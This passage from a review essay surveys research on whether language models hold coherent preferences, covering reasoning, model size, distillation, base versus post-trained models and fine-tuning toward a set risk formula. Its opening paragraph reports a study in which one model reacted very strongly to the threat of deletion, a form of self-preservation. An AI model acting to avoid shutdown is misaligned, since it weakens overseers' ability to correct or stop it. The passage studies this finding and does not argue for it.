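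*Beyond Mimicry*, by Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), found even less coherence by making models trade one thing against another. Models played a game in which earning the maximum points brought a penalty, such as being shut down. Of 48 combinations of model and type of penalty, 5 showed meaningful coherence and 26 showed no detectable preference structure. Claude 4.1 Opus reacted very strongly to the threat of deletion and not at all to the other penalties. A fixed list of forced choices could easily miss this, because it measures only which outcome a model prefers, not how much of one outcome it would give up for the other.

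### Does size or reasoning help?

Ajayi and colleagues tested six models with reasoning switched off and on. The share of curves that passed was:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning mattered more than size, and the middle model did best both times. In other models, the gains from reasoning were small, and GLM-4.5 got worse. Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing an investment, and position bias became stronger in all four. In Liu and colleagues' comparisons of summaries, reasoning also made the judgments of an untrained Llama 3 8B more cyclic. Reasoning seems to help only some models on some tests.

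Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation might make students more coherent than their teachers, because GPT-5.4-Mini beat the larger GPT-5.4. They did not test this, and their results are mixed. GPT-5.4-Nano is even smaller than Mini, but without reasoning it did much worse than GPT-5.4, and with reasoning it did no better. Supporting the idea would at least require knowing which models were distilled from which.

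### Do models inherit the authors' disagreements?

If incoherence comes from disagreement among authors, it should be worst on the subjects they argue about. Ajayi and colleagues found that, without reasoning, 68% of curves passed for outcomes about life and species, compared with 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. They interpret this as models reproducing contradictions in their training text. But they used only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species, so a few badly written ladders could account for the difference.

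Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, give much broader evidence, from 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. The models answered more consistently on uncontroversial topics such as Thanksgiving than on controversial ones such as euthanasia. However, the base models were more consistent overall than the fine-tuned ones, and about equally consistent on every topic. This is evidence against the idea that models are inconsistent because they imitate disagreeing authors, since base models imitate those authors most directly and should show their disagreements most clearly. A base model may spread its answers in much the same way whatever the question, which would look consistent without reflecting any firm view.

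Language models may also have some new dispositions. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, 20 models could write whatever they liked, and another model labeled 84% of the 400 essays "contemplative". The researchers then wrote questions to elicit similar text, and nearly every model preferred answering these to answering any category of real questions from people. The models also avoided longer versions of tedious tasks, such as sorting words, more than longer versions of creative tasks.

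The paper calls many of these preferences emergent because training does not obviously reward them. The aversion to tedium could still come directly from the authors the models imitate, since people dislike sorting lists too. A taste for musing about memory and attention is harder to trace to those authors, because most writing is nothing like that. But the study did not include base models for comparison, so the taste might have come with the assistant character.

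### Imitation or later training?

Ajayi and colleagues included one base model, GLM-4.5 Base. Only 10.1% of its curves passed, compared with 79.5% for the post-trained version without reasoning. This appears to be the opposite of Moore and colleagues' result, and strong evidence that coherence comes from later training.

However, much of the gap may come from the scoring. Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model by log-probability, while the other models had to write "A" or "B". A model that writes the same letter all seven times automatically passes the test of never falling, whereas seven almost equal probabilities in random order would have a 1 in 5,040 chance of passing. When the researchers fitted the closest steadily rising or falling curve to each set of win rates, it explained 96.4% of the variation for the base model and 95.7% for the post-trained one, so the two are about equally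 orderly by that measure. Neither this comparison nor the one by Moore and colleagues measured preference cycles, so the effect of post-training on them remains unknown.

Later training can certainly install a ranking on purpose. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose investments by the formula

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation and β the aversion to risk. They aimed for a β of 0.0045 and recovered 0.00456 from the model's choices on new menus. In effect, the model had a single teacher with perfectly coherent preferences.

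The student was still not coherent in every respect. After an early version of the training, its transitivity was 0.999, but its independence of irrelevant alternatives was only 0.587. Buchanan and Foster then added menus with a third option and other penalties for inconsistency, which raised independence to 0.800, although transitivity fell to 0.958. A student can apparently learn one teacher's ranking almost perfectly and still change its odds when an irrelevant option appears, unless training covers that situation too. Some of the incoherence in a student of several teachers would therefore occur even with a single teacher.

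*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) tested for a different failure, in which telling a model what is at stake changes its estimate of how likely something is. All six instruction-tuned models tested, from the Gemma and Qwen families, did this more than chance would explain. Fine-tuning with written-out reasoning reduced the distortion in the four smaller models, but was not clearly better than ordinary prompting with reasoning in the two larger ones. A student model whose probability estimates change with the stakes could choose inconsistently even if its values fit a single ranking.

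No published study seems to measure preference coherence in all of a distilled student, its teachers and their combined distribution. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) covers only post-training. It compares five sequences of fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to separate the effect of one stage from what the model inherited from earlier ones. The stages before the last normally used balanced data, and most of the models then showed no strong preference for either of two groups, with agreement scores close to one half. A model could get such a score by being evenly split on every question, or by firmly agreeing with one group on half the questions and with the other group on the rest.
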